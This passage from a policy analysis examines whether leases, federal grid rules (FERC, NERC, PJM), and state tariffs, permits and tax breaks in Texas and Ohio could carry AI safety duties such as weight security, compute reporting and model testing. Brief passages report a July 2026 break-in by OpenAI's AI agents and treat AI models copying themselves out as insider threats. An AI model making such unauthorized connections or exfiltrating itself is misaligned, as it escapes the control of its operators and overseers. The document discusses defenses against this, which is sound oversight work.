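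Recent reporting proposals therefore start with the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each developer log all the computing it uses in one database, recording the type of work, user and model for each entry. They concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how Anthropic divides its computing between uses, and the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access to internal data. A lease could require access to the part of such a log that covers the site, so that auditors could compare the company's figures with a chip count and meter readings there.

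A duty to report security incidents at the site does belong in the site's obligations. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose certain safety incidents, but it did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A lease could require the operator to report any unauthorized connection out of the building, whether a spy, an employee or an AI agent made it. The operator wouldn't first have to decide whether the event met a legal definition of AI harm. Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. They expect many defenses against foreign spies to work against it too, though their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

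### Testing a model that could be anywhere

An evaluation obligation concerns a model, which is a file that a company can copy to another building in minutes unless something stops it. Evaluators can often test the model online from their own offices, so they have no particular reason to visit the site where the company trained it.

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The agreements are with the developers, wherever their models are located, and the announcement gave the institute no power to delay a release. Government testing before release remains voluntary under Trump's order of June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, which Ansari sees as a weakness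 if a developer stops cooperating.

State laws likewise place duties on developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's scheme, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Such a law applies to the company in any building where it works, including one on private land with its own power plant.

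A lease could still add to a voluntary agreement with CAISI in three ways. It could require the developer to keep the agreement in force for as long as it occupies the site, which might be decades. It could set a minimum period for testing before release, whereas the announcement of the 2024 agreements mentions only access. And it could cover models that a company runs at the site but never releases, which matters if developers increasingly use their best models for their own research.

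The building matters most when security is tight. If the weights may not leave an SL5 enclave, outside evaluators who need direct access to them have to work inside it. They need a room, equipment and a security clearance, which are much easier to plan for before construction than to add afterwards. A lease that required SL5 but made no provision for evaluators could keep CAISI out.

Physical access could also help prove that the evaluators tested the right model, a problem that Scher and Thiergart raise. An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with that of the weights running on the site's chips. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the lease would have to specify how large an update triggers a new test. A matching fingerprint would confirm only that the two models are the same, not that the test was good, and Scher and Thiergart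 warn that many tests are still poor.

Duties about deployment, such as blocking customers who ask for help with a cyberattack, fit a site even less well. The company may serve the same model from dozens of data centers, so a duty attached to one of them covers only the requests processed there. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the safeguards.

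Strong security can partly solve this. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data center and monitoring it closely enough to see every use of the model. The company could then no longer serve the model from elsewhere. Few companies would accept that for a popular product, but some might for a powerful model they use only internally.

A government could also restrict what a building is used for. For a site meant only to serve models, Scher and Thiergart describe grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links out of it. The slow links can carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a large model together. An inspector could check those cables without seeing any of the company's code.

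### Matching obligations to sites

| Obligation | What it protects against | Can a site condition carry it? | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding, guards and controlled entrances | Break-ins and eavesdropping | Yes, if the lease sets it before construction | Review of building plans, then inspections |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Theft of weights over the network | Yes, though it restricts service to customers | Inspection of cables and network hardware |
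| Secure chips and supply-chain checks | Tampered equipment and compromised host computers | Yes, but depends on what chip makers sell | Purchase records and hardware tests |
| Staff vetting and two-person rules | Insiders | Yes for people at the site; remote staff need a company-wide duty | Personnel audits, perhaps with government screening |
| Protection of algorithmic insights | Loss of methods and know-how | Mostly no | Company-wide security audit |
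| Report of installed computing capacity | Growth that officials don't know about | Yes | Chip counts and meters, including on-site generation |
| Report of large training runs | Undisclosed frontier training | Partly; it covers only the work done at the site | Chip-use logs, spot checks and comparison with company-wide records |
| Report of break-ins and escapes by AI agents | Slow response to thefts and attacks | Yes, for events at the site | Network logs and protected channels for staff |
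| Model evaluation by CAISI | Dangerous capabilities or behavior | Weakly; it covers models present at the site unless the lease reaches further | Testing inside the site and matching fingerprints of the weights |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Misuse by customers | Poorly, unless the weights stay in one monitored site | Tests of the public service, from anywhere |
| Ban on large-scale training at a site that serves models | Frontier training outside the secured sites | Yes | Inspection of the links between groups of chips |

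## Can federal regulators make safety a condition of grid access?

The government can write safety obligations into the lease for a federal site, but data centers on private land have no federal lease. FERC, the federal body with the most say over grid access, could probably make a data center protect the grid from hackers. It almost certainly couldn't make a developer submit its models for testing, because Congress gave it power over electricity rates and reliability, not over what customers do with their electricity.

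### Who regulates what

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, such as a power plant's sales to a utility. States regulate retail sales to the final customer, local distribution lines and the siting of power plants. A data center that buys from a utility is a retail customer, however large, so a state commission usually oversees the price and terms of its supply, while FERC oversees the high-voltage lines that carry the power.

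FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which opened a case about PJM's rules on June 18, shows how this applies to large loads. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators and transmission owners study whether their lines can serve a new large load. It reasoned that these studies determine which upgrades the grid needs, and that the cost of those upgrades ends up in transmission rates. It left the states to decide the terms of the retail sale, who may sell to the data center, and where it can be built.

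FERC's rules mostly affect data centers indirectly. They bind PJM, the transmission owners and the "eligible customer", which is normally a utility buying transmission service on the data center's behalf. Some large customers can buy it themselves where state law or the utility allows. A condition aimed at an AI developer would have to pass from the utility to the site's owner, and from the owner to its tenant.

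FERC's authority over rates also largely excludes the Texas grid, because wholesale sales within ERCOT don't count as interstate commerce. That is a big gap, given that ERCOT had received 410 gigawatts of requests by March 2026.

### The two tests

Any term in a federal tariff must be "just and reasonable" and must not be "unduly discriminatory or preferential".

Roughly, a rate is just and reasonable if it lets a utility recover its prudent costs and earn a fair return without overcharging its customers. The test also applies to rules and practices, but only those that directly affect rates. A deadline for studying a new customer qualifies because delays and bad studies lead to wasteful upgrades. It would be much harder to show that a rule about how the customer trains its staff directly affects rates.

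Undue discrimination means treating similar customers differently without a good reason connected to the service they receive. Suppose two neighboring data centers each draw 200 megawatts. One trains frontier models, and the other stores bank records. If the training site's demand swings by 100 megawatts within a second, the grid operator can require that site, but not the other, to install batteries that smooth the swings. Once the batteries are working, the grid operator has no electrical reason to treat the two sites differently. A rule requiring only the training site to have its models tested would fail unless FERC accepted AI risk as a relevant difference between customers.

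Under section 205 of the act, a utility or grid operator proposes a new term, and FERC accepts it if it passes both tests. Under section 206, FERC or whoever brings a complaint must show that the existing tariff fails one of the tests before FERC can replace it. Anyone who wanted FERC to impose model testing would therefore have to prove that a tariff without model testing is unlawful. The rule would be easier to adopt if PJM proposed it under section 205, but PJM has no obvious reason to do so.

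A failed complaint in March 2026 shows how hard this burden can be to meet. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to determine that PJM may refuse large loads it cannot serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown that, without this power, PJM would break a legal requirement or its governing documents would be unreasonable (RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026)). FERC did acknowledge that the monitor had raised "very important issues", according to the New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). A power to refuse customers for poor AI safety would be even harder to establish than a power to refuse them for lack of electricity.

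### What the Supreme Court decided in 1976

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the Federal Power Act's repeated references to the "public interest" do not by themselves let regulators make AI safety a condition of grid access, even though preventing an AI disaster is surely in the public interest.

In 1972 the NAACP and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required those companies to adopt affirmative action programs and let individuals file complaints with the commission. The commission refused because it said it had no power to issue such a rule.

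All eight justices who took part agreed that the commission could not be required to police discrimination in general. Justice Stewart wrote that the words "public interest" in a regulatory law are not "a broad license to promote the general public welfare" but take their meaning from the law's purposes. The main purpose of the power and gas acts was to secure plentiful supplies of energy at reasonable prices, and nobody in the case had pointed to evidence that Congress also wanted to use them to end job discrimination.

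The decision left the commission a narrower power to consider discrimination where it affected rates. For example, if a court ordered a utility to give back pay to workers it had discriminated against, the utility would have paid twice for the same work, and the commission should stop it from charging customers for the second payment. Stewart also noted that the commission had authority to consider conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. He contrasted the commission with the Federal Communications Commission, which could justify its rules on broadcasters' employment practices by its duty to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups.

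### Applying the decision to AI

Suppose FERC required every data center above 50 megawatts to show that CAISI had tested the models trained there. Like the rule the NAACP wanted, this one would use the power regulator to pursue an important national goal that has little to do with the supply or price of electricity. The exception for costs wouldn't help FERC much, since a model's ability to explain how to make a biological weapon doesn't make transmission more expensive.

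A better argument for a safety condition is that some AI models may help hackers attack utilities, which would threaten the grid itself. But that threat doesn't depend on where the model was trained or how it got its power. A model trained abroad could do the same damage to PJM's network. The same reasoning would also let FERC regulate the maker of any software that hackers use, and a court would probably see that as the broad license the justices refused to give. Justice Powell also warned in 1976 against basing rates on costs that nobody could quantify without speculation, and the cost of a future AI-assisted attack would fit that description. FERC can no longer expect courts to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute, since the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

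A cybersecurity duty that protects the grid has a much firmer basis. If a hacker took over the power controls of a one-gigawatt campus and repeatedly switched its load on and off, the swings could destabilize the surrounding network. The duty would serve reliability, which FERC exists partly to protect. It wouldn't single out AI companies, because it could apply to any site whose sudden loss would disrupt the grid.

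Section 215, which Congress added to the act in 2005, also gives FERC explicit power to approve mandatory reliability standards for the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. A separate body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, which can cover cybersecurity. Unlike most of FERC's powers, this one extends to Texas.

NERC is preparing to apply its standards directly to data centers. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered it to address the risks that "computational loads" pose to the grid. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. If FERC agrees, a data center's owner and operator could have federal reliability duties directly rather than through a utility's contract. A tenant that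 only rents computing time would presumably fall outside both categories.

A grid-security standard would protect model weights only where the defenses that protect the grid also protect the weights. A thief who copies a model leaves the building's electricity use unchanged, so FERC has no clear reason to care about the theft. But the software that starts and stops jobs on thousands of chips can also make a site's demand jump or collapse. NERC could therefore have good reason to require strict access controls on that software, which would also make the weights harder for an intruder to reach. NERC could also require reports of break-ins, as its standards already do for utilities. A physical limit on outgoing data would be hard to justify as a protection for the grid.

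### From a national rule to six separate cases

FERC hasn't tried to impose an AI safety obligation, so nobody knows exactly where a court would set the limit of FERC's authority. But recent evidence indicates how far FERC is willing to extend that authority over data centers for ordinary electrical reasons.

FERC was moving cautiously even before 2026. Its December 2025 order on data centers next to power plants came out of a case it had opened that February (FERC, *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing*, 2025). FERC found PJM's tariff unreasonable but declined to decide whether it has jurisdiction over connecting retail customers to the transmission grid (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

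On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more directly to the interstate transmission system. Under the proposal, grid operators would study new loads together with new power plants, and each large load would pay the full cost of the upgrades it needed. Wright argued that connecting these customers was a critical part of open access to transmission and therefore a federal matter. FERC had historically avoided claiming authority over such connections, and state regulators objected, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

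Wright used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which allows the secretary to propose rules to FERC. A later secretary could use it to propose a safety obligation. FERC would have to consider the proposal but would not have to adopt it, and the limits on FERC's authority would still apply.

FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties. Just before its June 2026 meeting, it took the national rule off the agenda and opened a separate case for each of the six grid operators under its jurisdiction. In these "show-cause orders," FERC told each operator to explain why its tariff was still lawful or what changes would fix it. FERC kept the national proceeding open for regions without such an operator, including most of the Southeast.

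In the PJM order, FERC asserted its power over transmission studies but said it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of connecting large loads. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped this restraint would reassure the states, while Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its authority "if our hand is forced".

FERC also raised Wright's suggested threshold from 20 megawatts to 50. The higher threshold makes sense if the concern is sudden swings in demand, but it excludes the 30-to-45-megawatt training sites described earlier. The new rules are also meant to apply only going forward, and to give companies time to finish agreements that are nearly complete. A safety obligation added on the same terms would miss many of the campuses already under way.

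National security came up in the PJM order as a reason to move faster. FERC cited the White House's AI Action Plan when it discussed technologies that can quickly get more capacity out of existing power lines. It also cited comments from the Institute for Progress about study delays and speculative applications.

### The rejection of PJM's plan

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for handling new data centers. PJM had proposed an interim service for large loads and a set of rules, called "bring your own new capacity", for customers that arrange new power supplies. Under the plan, PJM could have curtailed large loads that didn't have matching new generation.

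According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC concluded that these parts of the plan either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to pass the two tests. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) summarized the objections as intrusion on state authority and possible discrimination.

The decision weakens the case for using grid access to impose duties about AI. PJM's proposal was meant to address a possible electricity shortage, which is about as close to the purposes of the Federal Power Act as a condition can get, yet it ran into both of the problems that a model-testing rule would face. FERC may have objected to details that PJM could change, so the rejection doesn't prove that every federal condition on large loads would fail. But a condition with no electrical purpose would be much harder to defend.

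FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of large-load customers. A registry is useful to anyone trying to find large data centers, but a grid operator needs to know about a site's demand and equipment, not its training runs. CAISI would also need a legal way to obtain the information.

The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. They apparently took all the time available, since the 60-day deadline plus the longest extension FERC had offered ended on Sunday, November 15. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the filings as sweeping reforms. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators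 file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), but none of these themes is a safety obligation.

PJM's review would take four to six times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for a large-load study, though it would also cover power plants. FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

### Telemetry and remote disconnection

Some of the technical requirements FERC is considering sound like tools for controlling AI. In its PJM order, FERC raised concerns that the tariff lacked several operating requirements for large loads. It asked PJM only to propose them or justify their absence, so they are not binding yet, although White & Case describes the June orders as directing transmission owners to impose them.

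| Possible requirement | Electrical purpose | Possible use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly forecasts and live readings of demand (telemetry) | Shows PJM how much power the site needs | Gives an upper limit on the site's computing, if officials also know its chips |
| Fast sensors, such as phasor measurement units | Catch swings too quick for ordinary meters | Could hint at large training runs, but cannot confirm them |
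| Equipment for remote disconnection | Lets PJM cut off the load to keep the grid reliable | Could interrupt a site, but not for reasons unrelated to the grid |
| Limits on how quickly demand may change, and rules for riding through disturbances | Prevent sudden shocks to the grid | Little or none |
| Disclosure of similar requests for the same customer | Deters speculative applications | Could reveal a developer's expansion plans |

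Remote disconnection is the most appealing of these to anyone who wants a way to stop a dangerous AI system, but FERC's example of its use was an emergency in which transmission equipment might otherwise be damaged. PJM would probably violate its own tariff if it cut off a data center because its model had failed a safety test. Disconnection might not stop the model anyway, because many data centers have backup generators and some have their own power plants. A remote switch also gives hackers something new to attack, which is another argument for grid-cybersecurity standards.

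FERC wants PJM to write any such requirements into its service agreements, because otherwise PJM may be unable to enforce them. A recent dispute suggests that grid operators can strictly enforce clear technical rules. PJM removed a 750-megawatt project by the nuclear company Oklo from its study process after finding gaps in the application, including a missing report on computer models of the plant. Oklo complained that the removal was unlawful, but FERC rejected the complaint on September 24, 2026, because Oklo had not shown that PJM broke its tariff. Oklo was trying to connect a power plant, but a grid operator could probably also turn away a data center that doesn't supply required information, provided that the requirement is in the tariff and FERC has accepted it.

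### Where Washington sells the power

In some places the federal government sells electricity as well as regulating it. As a seller, it can negotiate contract terms, much as it can on federal land, although its powers still come from particular statutes.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federally owned utility that serves Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. The president nominates its board, and TVA sets rates without FERC's approval. Under TVA policy, new loads above 100 megawatts need the board's approval. In November 2024, the board approved 150 megawatts for xAI's data center in Memphis, so a federal board has already had the chance to refuse power to a frontier AI developer.

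The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) can include contract terms that serve the purposes of the TVA Act, which mentions national defense and industrial development. A duty to protect model weights from foreign spies would fit those purposes better than it fits the Federal Power Act. Model testing might fit too, if it covered military or terrorist uses. But TVA sells most of its power through about 150 local utilities, so it would usually need a flow-down clause requiring the utility to bind the data center, and another requiring the data center to bind the developer renting it.

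Oak Ridge, which currently has no tenant, is in TVA's territory. A developer there could lease land from one federal body and use power supplied by another, so the federal government would have two chances to ask for the same security program.

The four federal power marketing administrations, Energy Department agencies that sell electricity mostly from federal dams, have less to bargain with. By law, they give preference to public bodies and cooperatives, and they have little electricity to spare for AI companies. A single 2-gigawatt campus would need about as much power as Hoover Dam generates at full output. Their transmission lines are a more promising route. The Bonneville Power Administration owns most of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, and the Western Area Power Administration runs lines across much of the West.

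Under a 1980 law, a utility's customer that adds 10 average megawatts or more of demand within a year generally doesn't qualify for Bonneville's cheapest power. The law is a precedent for treating large new loads differently, though Congress wanted to hold down other customers' bills.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the Energy Secretary temporarily order private companies to connect facilities or to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, including a sudden rise in demand. Recent orders have kept power plants available, such as Eddystone in Pennsylvania and one unit at Centralia in Washington State, but have led to disputes over who should pay. Public Citizen's *Protest of the Environmental Law & Policy Center*, which several other advocacy groups joined, concerned the costs of the Eddystone order. On October 19, 2026, FERC again rejected the Centralia owner's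 proposal for recovering its costs, but left it free to try again.

An energy secretary could conceivably order a utility to supply a data center that was important to national defense, and choose one with strong security. But the order has to respond to an electricity emergency, and courts would probably read the statute's reference to the public interest as narrowly as in 1976. The company would also gain little from the exchange. In the earlier illustration, the 90 days that an order lasts are worth about $600 million, which only just covers the cost of the security program, and the company would have no guarantee of a renewal.

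### What Congress could enact

Congress could remove most of these obstacles. In the 1976 case, the Supreme Court had no doubt that Congress could authorize the commission to fight discrimination, and a new statute could likewise give FERC a role in AI safety.

The quickest change might be for Congress to amend section 215 so that FERC could approve security standards for frontier AI data centers even where a theft of model weights would not affect the grid. NERC already writes standards and audits compliance, and it may soon have a list of data center owners and operators. But its standards often take years to develop, and the industry votes on them. NERC also has much more expertise in grid equipment than in protecting model weights.

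Hydropower licensing offers a model that would require less AI expertise from FERC. When a dam would occupy certain federal land, the agency managing that land can set conditions to protect it, and FERC must include them in the license. Congress could similarly have CAISI write the safety obligations, and FERC or the grid operator would only check for a valid certificate before granting service. This would also let CAISI delay a site, a power its voluntary testing agreements don't appear to provide.

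The statute would do better to define which developers or models it covers and then apply to any building they use. FERC's definition of a large load would be a poor choice, for the same reasons as any megawatt threshold. Congress would also have to include Texas explicitly and decide how to treat sites with no grid connection.

A direct duty on developers, like the one in Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, would be simpler and would cover every building. The main advantage of adding a grid condition is that a missing certificate can delay a campus before it opens, whereas a fine comes after a company has broken the rules. Each month of delay may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the condition a powerful sanction but a risky one if the certifying office is slow or arbitrary.

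A milder statute could leave ordinary grid service alone and offer faster studies or priority for upgrades only to companies that protect their model weights. It would need to state that AI security is a valid reason for treating customers differently, since FERC might otherwise have to reject the arrangement as undue discrimination. Senators could add such a term to the infrastructure bill that they voted to take up in November.

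## What can states and utilities require?

State governments have broader powers over data centers than FERC does. State commissions approve the price and terms of most data centers' electricity. State agencies and legislatures control many permits and tax breaks, and counties and cities control zoning. Several states now use these powers to impose conditions on data centers, mostly about electricity bills, reliability and water.

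### The duty to serve

A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, state law makes it serve anyone there who applies and pays, on terms the commission has approved. The utility can still ask for a deposit or make a customer wait for a new substation, because those terms concern the cost and safety of the service. But it can't choose customers by how responsibly they run the rest of their business. If a utility refused to connect a data center because the tenant hadn't let CAISI test its models, the company could complain to the commission and would very probably win.

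Even when a utility refuses new data centers on electrical grounds, the refusal may not last. AEP Ohio, the main utility in central Ohio, stopped accepting new data centers in the region because it was short of transmission capacity. In July 2025 the state commission told it to write special rates for data centers and then lift the moratorium, according to WYSU's *AEP Ohio to adopt separate rates for data centers* (2025).

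A utility could instead ask its commission to add an AI safety term to the tariff. The commission would need authority under state law to do so, and most state utility laws, like the Federal Power Act, are about rates and reliability. The utility also has little reason to ask, because it typically earns a return on the lines and substations it builds for new customers.

City-owned utilities and cooperatives often have more freedom. A House version of Texas Senate Bill 6 barred the state commission from limiting their power to add service requirements for large loads. A city council that wanted to try a security condition might start with its own utility, although "electric service requirements" probably wouldn't cover model testing.

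### Permits, zoning and tax breaks

Zoning conditions normally address a building's effects on its neighbors, such as noise and traffic. In a development agreement, the developer promises more than the zoning code requires, perhaps a new road or quieter generators, in return for a firm approval. The developer could also promise to meet a published security standard. But when a county asks for land or money in exchange for a permit, the US Constitution requires the demand to be connected to the harm the project would cause, and a county would struggle to show that a stolen AI model burdens the neighborhood.

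Local governments have the blunter power to stop approving projects. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center market, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

Many states also require a siting permit for large power plants and transmission lines. This gives them some control over campuses that generate their own power, but permit decisions usually depend on need, safety and environmental effects, so siting permits have the same weakness as zoning.

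Tax exemptions are the most flexible of these tools, since states don't have to offer them. Texas, for example, exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax if they invest at least $200 million and create at least 20 jobs. A one-gigawatt campus might buy $35 billion of chips and other taxable equipment. The exemption would be worth about $2.2 billion, more than three times the cost of the $600 million security program in the earlier illustration.

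Another advantage of a tax condition is that it often applies to the AI developer rather than its landlord, because the company that buys the chips normally claims the exemption. The state also keeps some influence after the site opens, because the company needs the exemption again whenever it replaces its chips.

Companies seeking incentives must often show that they wouldn't build without them. The National Law Review noted that early site-control and financial commitments, like those in Texas's draft connection rule, make this harder to show. A state that wants to attach a security condition to an incentive should therefore negotiate it before the company commits to a site.

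### AEP Ohio's minimum payments

Ohio's utility commission approved AEP Ohio's data center tariff on July 9, 2025, adopting a settlement among the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025). The tariff covers new data centers above 25 megawatts and existing ones that expand by more than that.

These customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. A company that reserves 300 megawatts and uses only 100 would pay for 255. The law firm Vorys instead describes 85% as a maximum, up from 65% under the old rates, that depends on the size of the load, so some customers may owe less. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* says customers get four years to reach their full demand. They must also post more collateral.

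Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Ohio manufacturers challenged the tariff, but the commission rejected the challenge, as News From The States reported. By February 2026 the dispute was on its way to the Ohio Supreme Court. Meanwhile, the commission has kept adding protections. It approved a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). On August 5, PUCO (2026) ordered AEP Ohio to shield other customers from data centers' effect on energy prices.

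AEP Ohio said that projected new demand in its queue fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 5,700 after the tariff's stricter terms took effect (Burke 2026, *Ohio Data Center Power Dispute Heads To State Supreme Court*). Its existing customers' combined demand peaks at 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts. Much of the lost demand was probably speculative, but the tariff may also have driven some developers to other states, and the total doesn't show how much of the drop came from each.

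The tariff works partly because it is easy to check. The contract fixes the reserved capacity, the meter records the use, and the utility sends a bill without having to judge whether the customer has behaved responsibly. A duty to report installed chips could be nearly as easy to check, since an inspector can count them. A duty to have "adequate" security would need someone to decide what is adequate, which a utility's billing department can't do.

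AEP Ohio's 25-megawatt threshold is also low enough to cover the 30-to-45-megawatt training sites described earlier. But the tariff exempts existing data centers that don't expand, so a safety term written the same way would not cover any model trained in them.

Other states are using similar tariffs. From January 2027, large customers in Virginia must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) called these tariffs the strongest tool for protecting utilities and ratepayers from the cost of failed projects.

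### Disclosure and curtailment in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6 sets duties for new or expanded loads of 75 megawatts or more, and lets the Public Utility Commission of Texas choose a lower threshold. These customers must prove site control, pay for studies, and disclose both similar requests for electric service elsewhere in Texas and any backup generators that can cover at least half of their demand. In the House version, a customer could leave out competitively sensitive details about its other requests, and the utility could share what the customer did disclose about them only with the commission and ERCOT. These limits make companies more willing to answer, but if a state copied them for a report on AI chips, CAISI couldn't see the report.

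The curtailment duties apply only when power is short. Once ERCOT has used the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility tell a large customer to switch to backup generators or cut demand. If the shortage requires rolling blackouts, data centers must accept curtailment too, Utility Dive reported when Governor Greg Abbott signed the law. Customers connected after 2025 must have the necessary equipment in place before they receive power.

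That last requirement would suit some security obligations well. A utility can check before switch-on that a disconnection device exists, and a security inspector could likewise check for shielded walls or a physical limit on outgoing data. Curtailment is easier to check afterwards, though, because ERCOT can see within minutes whether demand has fallen.

The House version would also have let a large load move up the connection queue if it committed for at least ten years to cut its demand on ERCOT's instructions, with financial penalties for failing to do so. A state could offer the same priority in exchange for security commitments, but it would have to justify giving priority to a customer that does nothing to relieve the grid.

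The law also lets the commission set conditions when a large load is built next to an existing power plant. In July 2026, the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that the site cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

The commission adopted its main connection rule on September 18, 2026, 15 months after the law took effect. The rule was softer than the March draft, dropping a nonrefundable fee and extending the deadlines for using reserved capacity, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) put the dropped fee at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt campus. Applicants now pay a flat $100,000 for the initial study. They can also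 fall 24 months behind schedule, instead of six, before the utility has to report unused capacity to ERCOT.

### The governor's audit

Abbott went well beyond Senate Bill 6 on August 3, 2026, when he ordered regulators to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any could proceed. ERCOT then had 474 gigawatts of requests, up from 410 in March. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what companies must disclose, including public subsidies, water use, on-site generation and who owns and controls the project. Abbott said regulators would deny a connection to any project that failed to comply.

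ERCOT told the commission that the audit covered 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand. It had already planned to spot-check the projects but moved the checks ahead of the grid studies (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By mid-September, it planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

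Regulators conceded at a legislative hearing on August 19 that they had no explicit authority to demand several of these items, including ownership information, and would rely on developers to answer voluntarily (Warner and Thornton, 2026, *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight).

Companies still have a strong reason to answer. At $200 million a month, a four-month delay would cost a one-gigawatt campus $800 million, though a project still years from opening might lose much less. So a governor who can delay the whole queue may get information that the law doesn't let regulators demand, at least until a company sues. The questions about ownership could easily include one about which AI developers will use the site. But an informal demand like this is a poor basis for a duty that must last for decades, because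 a later governor can drop it as easily as Abbott introduced it.

### A foreign-access law that could reach data centers

Texas regulators have also proposed something close to a security obligation. The Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021 bans agreements that would give companies tied to certain foreign countries, including China and Russia, access to or control over the state's grid. The law currently covers power plants and transmission companies, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In July 2026 the commission and ERCOT recommended extending it to large data centers and requiring them to register with the state (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, 2026).

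ERCOT's enforcement of the act shows how a grid operator can check security declarations. Companies attest that no foreign-linked affiliate can reach ERCOT's systems, and they report critical equipment bought from foreign-linked companies. *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)*, a presentation by ERCOT's general counsel (Seely, 2026), describes how staff compare a sample of companies' answers with commercial ownership records each week and question companies whose answers don't match. ERCOT can then reject or terminate the company, or refer it to the commission or the attorney general.

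Of the 1,527 companies that had to file by July 2023, 687 were late, and ERCOT terminated another 33 that never responded. It has also terminated one company for breaking the act. But the checks are better at finding hidden owners than hidden connections. Among active companies, 261 reported buying critical equipment from foreign-linked suppliers, nearly all of them Chinese. Every one attested that the supplier would have no unauthorized access, which an ownership database can't verify.

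Extending the act to data centers would protect the grid from foreign control of a large load. It wouldn't require anyone to protect model weights, and a spy who copied them without touching the power controls might not violate the act. But the state could use the same process to impose a simple AI security duty. For example, the owner could attest each year that any frontier developer at the site has had an outside security audit, and ERCOT could ask a sample of owners for the auditor's letter.

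Neither Texas nor Ohio makes power depend on protecting model weights, reporting training runs or testing models. If another state or a county has tied power, permits or tax relief to such a duty, it has attracted little notice. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, has proposed federal bills that would bar Chinese technology from American data centers and make data center companies criminally liable if their facilities power chatbots that endanger children (The Daily Signal's *Ken Paxton Unveils ‘Texas First’ Data Center Plan to Protect Grid, Communities*). The chatbot bill would hold these companies responsible for how models in their facilities behave, but through criminal law rather than as a condition of getting power.

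### Laws that follow the developer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate AI developers directly, so a company can't escape them by training its models in Texas.

| Measure | Who has duties | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
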